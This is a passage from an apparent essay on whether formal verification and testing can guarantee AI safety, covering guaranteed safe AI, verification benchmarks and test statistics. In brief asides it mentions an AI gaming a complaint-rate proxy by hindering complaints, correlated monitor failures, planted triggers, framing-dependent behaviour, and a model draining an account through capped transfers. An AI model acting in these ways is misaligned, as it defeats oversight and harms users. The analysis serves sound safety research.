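All the properties in the table describe a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Even ordinary language is hard to describe this way. Another benchmark in the competition uses two small classifiers, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical questions. Each sentence becomes a list of 30 numbers. The designers reworded every sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the versions, with a lower and upper limit for each number. The property to verify was that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

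The winner settled all 1,080 of these cases, with 418 proofs and 662 violations. These results are mathematically exact, but the box only loosely matches what people mean by "the same question". A rewording that nobody thought of might lie outside the box, where a proof doesn't apply. Many points inside the box may also correspond to no sentence at all, so a violation may never occur in practice.

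The problem is much worse for a property like harmlessness. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person and the world that are not in the text. A designer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

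A substitute, such as a low rate of user complaints, is easier to define, but substitutes tend to fail when a system optimises for them (Goodhart's law). An AI could reduce complaints by giving better advice, but also by making it harder to complain. These difficulties would remain even for a program so simple that Rice's theorem posed no obstacle.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend verification from a system's outputs to their consequences. What they call guaranteed safe AI has three parts:

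- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A verifier can check each of an AI's outputs without understanding the AI itself. This is a strong reply to Loosemore, because a plan can be easy to check even if the system that produced it is impossible to understand. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can check that a move is legal, however the player found it. But checking that an output is harmless is more like checking that a move is good, which is much harder because a move's quality depends on everything that might follow.

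Any such guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. The proofs about the drone in the table, for example, concern a small network that developers trained to imitate a drone's motion. If the imitation is poor, a real drone could crash without contradicting the proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors of this kind can add up. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

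(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this guarantees safety with a probability of 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Guaranteeing safety with a probability of 99% over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 0.00001. The real risk may be smaller, since many model errors do no harm, but the proof cannot assume that.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but avoids overstating it. Second, an AI could reliably carry out a dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough to plan in. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

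The first and third answers are good, but neither shows that a useful guarantee is possible. The second is weaker because an AI needs to find only one harmful plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan the AI might choose. An AI's ability to predict the world also doesn't give anyone else a model they can inspect.

They suggest a better way to handle people, who are especially hard to predict. The model can include a whole range of human behaviour, and the verifier can check that the system meets its specification across all of it. For example, a car that always keeps enough distance to stop, whatever the driver in front does, is safe in this respect without anyone having to predict what that driver will do. The method is less useful for an AI that gives advice, because almost any advice can lead to harm, depending on what people do with it.

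Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could measure starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

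These criticisms count heavily against the most ambitious versions of the idea. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit, which would require a great deal of biology that is not yet known. They also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser will not make any sequence on a fixed list requires hardly any biology, but the proof gives no protection against dangerous sequences that are not on the list.

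The proposal's main public test has since moved towards narrower problems. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. In November 2025, ARIA stopped a strand of the programme that would have paid a team to develop the machine learning such a system needs. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon "by default" as leading models improved. Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme is turning its verification tools into open infrastructure, and ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

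Engineers can often write down exactly what a program or chip should do. Nguyen describes formal verification as either hard to scale to modern AI designs or mostly limited to settings where people can specify correctness precisely.

### Proofs have become much cheaper

ARIA was right to expect rapid progress in writing proofs. In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and agents at Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra with a very long proof. Each project took less than a month.

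Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof, however hard it was to find. People could therefore rely on a proof from an AI that might be deceptive, provided that the proof establishes the right statement.

In mathematics, stating a theorem is usually easier than proving it. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on what this meant for more than 350 years before anyone could prove it. People have not yet agreed on a statement of what it means for an AI system to be harmless. A proof checker also cannot detect when a statement fails to capture what its author wanted. For example, if a specification defines harm as physical injury, there could be a valid proof that an AI that empties people's bank accounts satisfies it.

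Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and looking for cases where two of them conflict. This would speed up the work, but somebody would still have to decide which specification was right in each case.

AI tools can make the work less expensive, but the hardest cases remain difficult. The program that came second in the 2026 competition was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It gave no wrong answers but settled only 111 of the 200 cases involving small transformers. Some true statements about a large network may have no proof short enough to find, however many agents search.

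### What testing supports

When nobody can prove a property, developers rely on tests. Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^10,000

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it passes 10,000 trials without a failure is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. Testers who see no failures in 10,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. In general, n trials without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

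Worden imagines a device that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it answers 10,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, we can be confident that it gets fewer than 0.03% of such questions wrong. He is right that this doesn't show that the device always multiplies correctly. But the calculation requires no knowledge of how the device works, so he goes too far when he writes that a network that passes a test has passed only that test.

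Even a failure rate of 0.03% would produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

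Combining safeguards can reduce the number of trials needed. If each of two monitors misses one attack in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a million. But if both miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing, and monitors built from similar models may well miss similar attacks.

All these figures are also reliable only if use resembles the test, and it may not. The conditions may differ, and Nguyen gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows on grass much better than cows on a beach. People may adapt after the test, for example by driving more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Some users also deliberately look for failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A model could even contain a planted trigger that testers have no practical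 way to find.

The model may also behave differently in two situations where testers expect it to behave the same. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that the quality of one model's work changed with how the task was framed.

### Loosemore's corollary and Wilson's target

Researchers have used programs to prove guarantees about trained image classifiers, even though these consist of tangled, nonlinear mechanisms that nobody derived from a theory. This is a counterexample to Loosemore's conclusion that guarantees are impossible if AI systems that work are complex. His conclusion is much more plausible for the guarantee that he and Yudkowsky were arguing about, that an AI with general intelligence will be friendly. Nobody has proved that about any system, and no current method comes close.

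Complexity helps to explain why verification programs struggle with small transformers and cannot yet handle broad properties of large language models. But even if every step an AI took were easy to follow, nobody could prove it friendly until somebody defined friendliness. Loosemore's argument is about deriving behaviour from mechanisms, so it does not cover this second obstacle, which would remain even if he were wrong about complexity.

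Wilson asked only for a proof that an AI's goals will always stay within set bounds. The 2026 competition includes proofs of the same form for learned controllers. One benchmark tests whether a controlled system that starts in a safe region will always remain there, using 12 networks with between 1,000 and 4,000 weights. The winning program proved this for six networks, without having to predict the system's path within the region, and found violations in the other six.

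But in those problems the region is a range of measurable quantities, such as positions and speeds. Nobody can yet read a language model's goals from its weights, let alone define the set of weights that corresponds to acceptable goals. Wilson's target doesn't require predicting everything an AI will do, but it still requires specifying the region.

Developers can more easily limit what a model can do. Worden recommends enclosing the neural network in a simpler system that people can analyse and that can veto the network's outputs. For example, payment software can block every transfer above £100, whatever the model requests. A programmer can prove that this limit holds without knowing anything about the model. But the proof covers only single transfers, so the model could still empty an account £100 at a time unless somebody had thought to limit the total as well.
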